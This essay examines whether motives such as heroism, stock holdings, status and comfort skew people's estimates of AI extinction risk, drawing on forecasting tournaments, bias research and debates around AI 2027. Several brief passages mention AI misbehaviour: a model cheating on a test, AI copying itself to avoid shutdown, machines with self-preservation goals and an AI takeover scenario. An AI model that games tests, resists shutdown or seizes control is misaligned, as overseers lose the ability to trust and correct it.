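A pessimist who is told that she only wants to be a hero can answer that the people building AI want to be heroes too, and earn a lot more from it. If she is right, other people's estimates may be too low for much the same reasons that hers may be too high.

### Companies that mean to save the world

Wei Dai has argued about strategy with Yudkowsky's circle for more than a decade. He thinks heroic responsibility, the duty to get a job done whatever it takes, has helped create the danger from AI. Several companies are racing to build superintelligence, and Dai says they are forcing it on humanity without consent or political legitimacy. Each thinks, or at least says, that trying to save the world justifies this. Dai acknowledges that the founders may have picked up this attitude without reading Yudkowsky.

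One of Dai's examples is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman. If Altman believed the board was obstructing the company's mission, heroic responsibility seems to have permitted or even obliged him to fight back. Dai thinks the idea might make sense if people could easily overcome their biases. Since they can't, he would rather rely on boards, informed consent and the separation of powers, which a hero may feel entitled to ignore. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he writes that trying to make people more capable of pursuing large goals will probably just produce more people like the founders of OpenAI and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

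Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that most powerful people aren't taking heroic responsibility at all. He thinks Amodei and Altman want global power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility for the world, and that Altman puts power first. In his view, people who feel responsible for a problem stay with it long after others would give up and often turn down money and prestige, while people who want power move to whichever problem is fashionable. These are only Pace's impressions of people's characters.

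Another commenter thought the founders had misunderstood Yudkowsky, if they were following him at all, because he has written a lot about keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high. The commenter added that almost any founder would resist being thrown out. But Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky himself first proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If the inventor of heroic responsibility drew that conclusion from it, others probably will too.

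Someone else joked that all these would-be heroes were going to doom everybody, so it was up to him to stand against them. Campaigning against the AI companies is also a heroic role.

Wanting power and wanting responsibility affect a founder's estimate of the risk in much the same way, because either way he needs a reason why his own company should be the one to build superintelligence. Suppose he honestly puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if a rival builds it first and 20% if he does. To feel more necessary, he could talk himself into 40% and 10%. If he has an even chance of winning the race, his p(doom) is 25% in both cases, so nobody could tell from it that the difference he thinks he makes has tripled.

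Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming reckless, and some effective altruists now say the same about Anthropic. In an online discussion of AI strategy, one participant feared that every company would think it could be the careful one and use that as a reason to carry on. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wonders whether being right about AI led effective altruists to help build it.

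Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", that will test humanity. The word "inevitable" is convenient for a builder, because if nobody can prevent superintelligence, his company isn't to blame for bringing it about and can take credit for handling it well. But Amodei is also a pessimist, with a p(doom) of 10–25%, and henryaj says the heads of nearly all the leading companies now want an international agreement to slow or pause development. So even if heroism biases builders, it hasn't led all of them to say that AI is safe.

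### Salaries and shares

Money should push estimates down more reliably, since people who own shares in an AI company usually have a reason to play down the danger. Pace says in an argument that thousands of people at these companies are making millions of dollars. This isn't a payroll figure, but Kokotajlo's stock options show that at least one researcher had that much at stake.

Suppose Petra had joined an AI company instead of a charity, owned $3 million of its shares and put the risk at 20%. She would be helping to build something she thought had a one in five chance of killing her family. She could resign, persuade herself that the risk was really 2%, or decide that the company was safer with her in it. The last option would let her keep her shares and her self-respect without lowering her estimate.

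Dai expects something like the second response, because he thinks people tend to ignore the risks they create if admitting them would lower their status. The third response would explain why so many well-paid insiders are openly worried. Senior employees presumably own more shares than junior ones, so if Samuel Marks is right that they also worry more, financial interest hasn't overridden every other influence on their views.

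Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. They were clearly willing to speak out despite their pay. But an employee gives up much less by asking the government to slow everyone down than by resigning, and a slowdown for everyone doesn't put their own company behind its rivals.

Pace thinks Anthropic does more than any other company to tempt people who care about extinction into silencing themselves. If so, the public would hear less from these people about the risk, even if their private estimates never changed.

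A company's interest can also change direction. In The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building God*, a climate reporter finds Amodei's warnings eerily familiar. The reporter says fossil-fuel companies backed efforts to play down global warming, then began to imitate scientists' warnings once policymakers seemed to be taking them seriously. An AI company might similarly gain from reassurance one year and alarm the next, and employees who hold its shares would gain with it.

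### Comfort, solutions and sobriety

An optimist can go on saving for retirement and sleeping well. Someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing has even more to lose by accepting a high p(doom). Psychologists have long known that people expect to have better luck than their peers, but that finding doesn't clearly apply to extinction, which would happen to their peers as well.

Whether optimism is also socially easier depends on the company one keeps. Bringing up human extinction is probably awkward at a product launch, but among effective altruists it can be more awkward to be hopeful. A co-founder of one AI start-up says that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor".

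People who work on AI safety have a reason to be optimistic too. Dai worries that a movement to solve AI's problems will create people whose identities, livelihoods and social status depend on having solutions. They would then find it hard to accept that some of the problems can't be solved in time without a decades-long pause. A researcher in this position wants the danger to be large, so that her work matters, but she also wants her method to work, which would make the danger smaller. It is not obvious which wish would affect her p(doom) more.

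Dai includes himself. He was already interested in decision theory, the study of how an agent should make choices, when Yudkowsky's ideas made it look central to humanity's survival. He disagreed with some of those ideas and said so, but thinks he may not have argued hard enough because he had benefited from them.

Sceptics can enjoy feeling that they are the only sensible people in the debate. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport says that the leaders of the AI companies are "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to act reasonably. The first reader to comment quoted the line, added "Nailed it", and called the leaders sci-fi fanboys. So there is an audience for dismissing claims about AI as well as for fearing it, and Newport's title combines a dismissal with a warning.

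Sceptics also risk less embarrassment than pessimists when they forecast extinction, because nobody would be left to criticise them if it happened, while pessimists can be criticised if humanity survives. If people care about their reputations, this should lower the estimates of extinction risk they state. Sceptics could still be embarrassed by a lesser disaster that left survivors.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which argues against Scott Alexander, concedes that there is "a lot of motivated reasoning" on its own side, among critics of AI safety. Its example is people who argue that America must sell China its best chips to beat China, because otherwise China will develop its own chip industry. That bias is about trade policy, though, and someone could hold it whatever their p(doom).

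### Seeing bias in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, a 2002 paper, the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people mostly notice other people's motives rather than their own.

The researchers first described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Stanford students may in fact be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.1 against 5.9. In a survey at San Francisco's airport, 76 travellers showed the same tendency.

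People thought they were about as prone as anyone to procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are easy to notice in oneself. But they can easily miss their own motivated reasoning, because it feels like being convinced by good arguments.

In the next study, 91 students compared their characters with those of other Stanford students, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people rate themselves this way, and the researchers asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves.

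The last study used pairs of students who took a test of "social intelligence" with made-up results. One student in each pair was told that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. The students in those 15 pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test, and gave their partners 4.3 out of 7 and themselves 3.6.

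Most of that difference came from the winners, who saw a lot of bias in the losers' complaints. The losers saw about as much bias in themselves as in the winners. The study had only 15 pairs of students, so it is weak evidence about how people who have done well out of AI judge others' complaints about it.

The general finding has stronger support. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites later research that also found it, including in children. Besides the wish to think well of oneself, Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main causes. People look inwards for signs of bias, and they assume they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% will therefore each suspect the other of bias, whichever is closer to the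 truth.

Knowing about these motives doesn't seem to help much. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo says he often talks in the abstract about how incentives skew people's thinking, but accepted a job at an organisation called Resolution without allowing for this effect, which he now considers a significant mistake. Concern for status probably also makes such admissions rare. Dai points out that moral positions are partly a competition for status, and that admitting this is bad for one's status.

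### Where an accusation of bias leads

Alexander thinks that accusing people of bias is usually unproductive. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he shows that it is easy to find a bias on either side of a question. People might favour a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or because Boeing lobbied for the contracts. They might oppose it because they hate new technology or prefer green forests. Some supposed biases only rename the opinion they are meant to explain. Saying that "anti-tech populism" makes people want to regulate technology companies explains very little, and the same is true of saying that "doomerism" gives people a high p(doom).

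He also can't find a clear rule for when a personal stake should count against someone. If a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more to lose but probably knows more about teaching. People tend to call the affected person an expert when they agree with her and biased when they don't. Like the teacher, a safety researcher at an AI company has both inside knowledge and a salary at stake.

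One of Alexander's readers objected that some of his cases are about what to do, while others are about facts. The teacher's feelings about her pay are a reason to think twice before cutting it, but a tobacco executive's feelings about his income have nothing to do with whether cigarettes are dangerous. P(doom) is also a question of fact, so a personal stake can make someone's estimate more credible only if it comes with better information.

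Alexander does think it is fair to raise a bias if the listener doesn't know about it, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. Listeners probably already know that people who work on AI safety think it is important. An expert's undisclosed shares in an AI company would be a better example, and they would usually be a reason to suspect that the expert's estimate of the risk was too low.

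Pessimists would gain if people shared his caution and stopped asking about their motives, and he later helped to write *AI 2027*. But sceptics and AI companies would gain just as much.

### Do opposite biases cancel?

Opposite biases can cancel out in an average even when every individual estimate is wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 20%. A hundred pessimists each add 15 points because they want to be rescuers, and a hundred builders each subtract 15 because they own shares. The average is still 20%, but half of these people say 35% and the other half say 5%.

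Even the average is right only because the two groups and their biases are equal in size. If the builders lowered their estimates by only 5 points, the average would be 25%. If the biases were equal but journalists interviewed three pessimists for every builder, their readers would see an average of 27.5%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for real pessimists and builders.

Equally strong motives can also produce unequal errors when the evidence supports a risk near 0% or 100%, because estimates can't go beyond those limits. If the evidence supported a risk of 2%, a builder could underestimate it by at most 2 points, while a pessimist could still overestimate it by 15. The average of their estimates would then be 8.5%, more than four times the supported figure. If the evidence supported 98%, the average could be too low for the same reason. So the symmetry reply is weakest for someone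 who already thinks the true risk is tiny, and a pessimist who uses it to persuade that person has assumed part of what she wants to prove.

Opposite motives might also offset each other in one person, such as an employee who owns shares in her AI company and wants to save the world. But she may satisfy both motives without changing her p(doom), by deciding that her company is the safe one.

A critic's bias also doesn't show that the pessimist he criticises is unbiased. If a listener discovers that a sceptic enjoys looking sober, she should give less weight to his verdict that AI is harmless, but she has learned nothing about whether a need for purpose raised Petra's estimate to 40%. If both opinions turn out to be worthless as evidence, she should keep her own earlier estimate, even if it is far from the midpoint between theirs.

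The symmetry reply does defeat one argument, that people should believe the sceptics *because* the pessimists have motives. That argument works only if the sceptics' motives are weaker, and critics rarely try to show that they are.

### Listening when everyone has a stake

Pronin and colleagues warn that each side would probably dismiss an impartial panel appointed to judge the dispute as biased against it, as partisans often do with neutral parties. They recommend using third parties to look for common ground instead, and assuming that one's opponents are as honest as oneself, though not more honest. A listener to the argument about AI would then accept that both Petra and the sceptic believe what they say, and still ask how each of them came to believe it.

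A reader can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests. An alignment researcher who says that her own method won't work in time gives up a lot by saying so. A builder who calls AI dangerous is a less clear case, because the danger may lower the value of his shares but also make him more of a hero.

Agreement between people with opposite motives is also stronger evidence than agreement between allies. If a campaigner and an AI company both report that a model cheated on a test, the wish to frighten people can't easily explain the company's report. But the campaigner and the company's staff may have learned to think about AI from the same few writers, so their agreement about p(doom) would be weaker evidence than their agreement about the test.

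The listener has a stake too, since she presumably wants to live and might not want her friends to think she has joined a cult. Alexander tries to correct his own biases by reading the other side. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for the best communist books he can find. Someone who would be relieved to learn that AI is safe could start with the most careful argument that it isn't, and someone who has built her life around the danger could start with Wheaton's prize-winning essay.

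## What evidence could show that these motives bias estimates?

To test the self-interest critique directly, a researcher would need to find out how much purpose, status and attention each person gets from the cause, how much they know about AI and the arguments over its dangers, and what their p(doom) is. If people who gain a lot gave higher estimates than equally knowledgeable people who gain little, that would be initial evidence for the critique.

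A correlation between these rewards and high estimates would only be a start, because many people who gain a lot from the cause chose it when they were already worried. A better test would assign the rewards at random. Suppose a charity has 200 suitable applicants for 100 one-year posts and draws lots. All 200 give their p(doom) before the draw and again a year later, and in the meantime the charity sends the losers everything the winners read. If the winners' average rises from 20% to 30% while the losers' stays at 20%, something about having the job raised their estimates. These motives might still not be the cause, because the winners also spent a year talking with worried colleagues and may have heard good arguments that nobody had written down.

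Controlling for knowledge can also hide a bias. If Petra's need for a purpose makes her read every alarming paper she can find, her reading is part of the bias, and comparing her only with people who have read the same papers would miss it.

Sometimes an accident can do the work of a lottery. FTX had a charitable fund that supported work on AI risk, and when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, its grantees lost money for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. A researcher who had their estimates from before and after could check whether they fell compared with those of people who had other funders. (Looking at the grantees alone wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT came out the same month.)

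None of the studies below measured what people gain from their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the social and personality factors behind people's views as a subject for future research. The closest ones compare people who probably have a lot at stake with people who probably have less.

### Experts against superforecasters

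Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, usually over a year or two, and most have no career or reputation that depends on AI being dangerous. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 experts and superforecasters together for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

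An eightfold gap fits the self-interest critique, but it would also be expected if the experts knew more, or if people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on it. Recruitment probably widened the gap too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those who took the subject most seriously.

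In the tournament, nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The institute says specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear war. Specialists may therefore tend to give high estimates for whatever danger they study. Having a stake in the subject could cause this, and so could knowing more about it. The rewards peculiar to AI, such as a place in Yudkowsky's circle or a viral resignation post, then look less important as an explanation, though some of the nuclear specialists may also have been effective altruists.

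People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Someone who wanted only to make AI safety look important would have no reason to raise the other estimates. A generally gloomy outlook or a willingness to take unfamiliar dangers seriously would explain the pattern.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such results, the experts had given the outcome an average probability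 of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

These results fit poorly with deBoer's suspicion that people exaggerate how much AI will change the world because they want to live in momentous times. On these questions, the people with the biggest stake in AI underestimated it. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had less reason to exaggerate.

This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which included the price of hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no consistent link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk.

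The institute's regular panel, the source of its 2026 estimates of an AI catastrophe, also includes superforecasters and members of the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, and it returns to some of the same questions later. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about AI's abilities:

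| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |

Both groups had also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society over the previous nine months, the superforecasters by about twice as much. In the next survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a disaster by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. The superforecasters, who have little to gain from AI being important, have therefore reached much the same view of its importance as the experts. But a disaster that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction, so this agreement can't explain or excuse the earlier gap in p(doom).

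A study of motives also has to account for how people use numbers. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought the subject through and the superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities, but nobody knew how much less. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If some people say 10% to mean "I have no idea" and others mean one in ten, a researcher could mistake this difference in usage for a difference in motive.

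### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and couldn't absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group much more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

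The 11 worried experts gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, gave a median of 0.10%. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing with each other in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%.

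So a lack of study doesn't explain these sceptics' low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of movement raises the question of how much people's beliefs depend on arguments, on worldviews they find hard to put into words, and on "potentially non-epistemic factors". They cite research on motivated reasoning here, but they don't suggest that such reasoning affected one side more than the other.

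The study does give some idea of these worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

The two groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in nearly every part of the economy. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to one of a group of terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. So the sceptics, who got no sense of purpose from worrying about AI, still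 thought it quite likely to go very badly in the end.

The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. A critic could argue that people who want to be rescuers have a reason to predict an earlier date, because a catastrophe in 2450 doesn't need a rescuer today. This motive would bias estimates of timing more than estimates of danger, and forecasts that come due over the next few years can test for that bias.

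One small finding goes against the idea that attention raises estimates. Six of the worried experts lowered theirs during the project, and three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. If they had wanted an audience, they had just got one, and they responded by becoming less pessimistic. (It was only three people, reporting on themselves.)

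Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether people like them changed their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, which would fit the claim that people want their friends' respect. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

Personality is a rival explanation that doesn't involve rewards. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the worried experts were more open to new experiences. A commenter on the earlier tournament had suggested giving everyone a personality test and adding a third group of academics who were neither superforecasters nor experts on existential risk. If open-minded people are more likely both to join unusual causes and to accept unusual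 arguments, purpose and p(doom) would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

### Does knowing more make people more worried?

Pessimists often say that sceptics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, how familiar they were with ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the claim that almost any goal would give an advanced AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

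People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger on a more specific question. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the others.

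Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. He also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on people's opinions, but a short passage can't replace years of study, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

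His survey also shows why knowledge is so hard to separate from motive. About 9% of the participants, roughly ten people, worked on AI safety. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. These ten people knew the arguments best, but they had also chosen the field, and their jobs depended on the danger being real. Most of them had been on the fellowship that paid for the survey. Their knowledge, their careers and the fellowship all predict low agreement, and a survey that asks each person once can't show how much each contributes.

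Estimates from people who know the arguments thoroughly and gain nothing if the danger is real would help separate the influence of these motives from that of the arguments. The sceptics in the eight-week project come close to fitting that description, and their estimates stayed at about 0.1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they were sceptical, so their estimates can't show what informed people without a stake usually conclude. A fairer test would be to recruit people with no opinion about AI, pay them to study it for 80 hours, and then ask them to estimate the risk.

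### Estimates that go against the speaker's interests

Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and also said that existing models posed a "low" risk. Someone who cared only about raising alarm would have had little reason to add that. But his company sells existing models, so the claim was also convenient for him.

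Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. It would be odd marketing, since he said the company had no plan for keeping control of superintelligence. But a suspicious reader can still see how the post could serve the company, because the most flattering pair of beliefs for a careful AI company might be that its present products are safe and that future ones will be so dangerous that only a careful company should build them.

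Outsiders can at least check the claim about present models. Anthropic made it in a risk report that, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), ran to 186 pages and also covered automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of the report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and thought the report's evidence was far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

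METR matters more if AI is dangerous, so agreeing that the current risk was low went slightly against its interests. Its judgement and Hubinger's are also evidence against the idea that worried people see every AI system as catastrophic. If old distress shaped their whole view of AI, as Valentine suggests it does for some people, one might expect them to find current models terrifying too. Both judgements give little reassurance about future models, because METR's main reason for calling the risk low will no longer apply as models improve.

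Another kind of evidence comes from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing the methods behind modern AI, became famous for it, and started warning the public about extinction only late in their careers. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Bengio's warning that it could happen within ten years, through machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

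Neither of them needed AI risk to get an audience. They also had an obvious motive to reach the opposite conclusion, since few people want to believe that their life's work might kill their grandchildren. So the search for status is a poor explanation of why they changed their minds, though it could help explain why they still hold their new view. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit to develop safer AI, which gives him a stake he didn't have when he first became worried.

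The evidence should include experts who did not become alarmed about AI as well as those, like Hinton and Bengio, who did. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with both of them, and he thinks the risk is effectively zero. All three had much the same knowledge, so neither that nor the prize can account for their disagreement. LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years, which gave him an interest in reassuring people, but Hinton became alarmed despite having worked for Google.

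### What would January 2028 show?

In mid-2025 Valentine proposed a date for checking whether emotion was causing the alarm about AI. If January 2028 still felt basically like 2025, he wrote, the LessWrong community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He hoped that setting the date in advance would make it harder to find excuses later.

One commenter replied that 2028 was the wrong year to pick. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines expected the decisive period to be about 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would contradict hardly any of their forecasts. Another commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be better, because companies probably couldn't keep increasing their computing power at the current rate beyond about 2030.

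Valentine hadn't known this. Almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. A third commenter thought other outsiders would have the same impression, because the most dramatic forecasts had the best websites and the most publicity. If nothing much had changed by 2028, this commenter said, it would at least show that whatever brings such forecasts to people's attention had misled them. That seems right, but it would be weaker evidence against the quieter pessimists who had expected 2035 all along.

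The condition also looks unlikely to be met. AI changed so much between mid-2025 and December 2026 that 2028 would feel like 2025 only after a remarkable reversal.

Valentine expected things to look worse in 2028 whatever happened. He asked what people would see if the alarm came from distress and not from the state of AI, a question he thought most of the replies missed. He compared the talk of doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher.

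He himself suggested that distressed forecasters would keep choosing dates that were too early. He considered this a slow and noisy test, but it is a good one, because someone who weighs evidence fairly shouldn't be able to predict which way she will next change her mind. If Petra says "three years" in 2025, 2027 and 2029, a listener can guess what she will say in 2031, and something other than news about AI is determining her estimate.

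Two people in the same discussion don't fit that pattern. One first thought about superintelligence in the 2000s and expected it between 2035 and 2045, gave up on those dates by about 2018 because progress was too slow, and returned to them after the first ChatGPT models. The other co-wrote *AI 2027*. Asked whether they had honestly thought the timeline was that short, this writer said yes, but that over the past year their estimate had moved back by about a year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. They said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see the date move later, which hadn't happened between 2020 and 2024. Few people's reputations depended more on an early date, yet the writer had moved away from it within months of publication.

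### *AI 2027* at the end of 2026

In the scenario, AI speeds up research at a leading AI company in 2026 and begins to do the work of junior programmers. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. By the end of that year AI is running its own research, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The first part of *AI 2027* has gone roughly as described. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. On METR's test of software tasks, one model released in preview that spring could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80% success. The median expert and superforecaster on the institute's panel had expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. So *AI 2027* looks considerably better than the forecasts of people who thought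 such progress was fantasy. But the steps that would distinguish it from other forecasts of fast progress are all still to come, starting with the superhuman programmer in March 2027.

The scenario's success so far supports its claims about what AI can do much more than its claim about what AI will do to us. Suppose Petra thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040, and a 40% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Her p(doom) for that period is 20%. Tom agrees with the 50% but thinks superintelligence would have only a 1% chance of killing everyone, so his p(doom) is 0.5%. If AI then improves so fast that they both raise the 50% to 90%, Petra's p(doom) goes up to 36% and Tom's to 0.9%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 40.

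The speed of AI progress may matter a little more than this, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its panel put the risk of catastrophe five times higher for rapid progress than for slow, and that optimists and pessimists both gave the shorter time to prepare as a reason. That could justify raising both Petra's 40% and Tom's 1% somewhat, but it doesn't show which of them had the right estimate to begin with.

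A slowdown wouldn't help people estimate the second number either. One of Valentine's commenters pointed out that if AI in 2028 were no better than in 2025, people should expect superintelligence later but would know no more than before about how dangerous it would be.

### Can a forecast of doom be wrong?

Critics complain that nothing could count against a forecast of AI doom. If the predicted year passes without disaster, the forecaster can name a later one. Valentine noticed that if the predictions in *AI 2027* fail, its supporters can also say that the scenario became so famous that people changed course. He asked for help in making such predictions easier to check.

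The only conclusive test of the risk is to build a superintelligence without having solved alignment and see what happens. One commenter compared this to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded", but also listed findings that would be reassuring beforehand. One would be discovering that the first superintelligences could run only on enormous, tightly linked banks of computers, which would make them easier to contain. Another would be a slowdown in the invention of better AI methods even as AI did much of the programming, which would suggest that AI couldn't improve itself very quickly.

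The worried experts in the eight-week project also named results that would change their minds. One of the best tests was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The worried experts would become less worried if no group found this. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, so a positive finding would make them more worried.

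Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% to show how much a very informative question could matter. One answer, which has a 20% chance, would lower her estimate to about 6%, and the other would raise it to about 30%. A belief that can fall from 25% to 6% after one result is not immune to evidence. Still, the question about METR would on average close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical worried expert and a typical sceptic. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after 2030.

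The final outcome will be a weak test of moderate estimates too. Suppose someone is evenly split between a forecaster who says 1% and another who says 20%, and she is still alive in 2100. The first forecaster gave this a 99% chance and the second 80%, so she should now be about 55% confident in the first, up from 50%. If the second had said 95%, the odds would be about 20 to 1 against him. Like the record of past alarms, survival would count heavily against only the most extreme estimates, so it would do little to vindicate someone who says 1%.

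The complaint about falsifiability also applies to the critics' theory, because they can use it to explain anything Petra does. If she raises her estimate, they can say she wants to be a heroine. If she lowers it, they can say she wants to look reasonable, and if she leaves it alone, they can say she has too much invested to change. A critic could test the theory by recording a prediction now. He might predict that people who joined AI safety charities in 2026 will have raised their estimates by 2028 more than equally worried applicants whom the charities turned away, and agree to drop the charge if they haven't.
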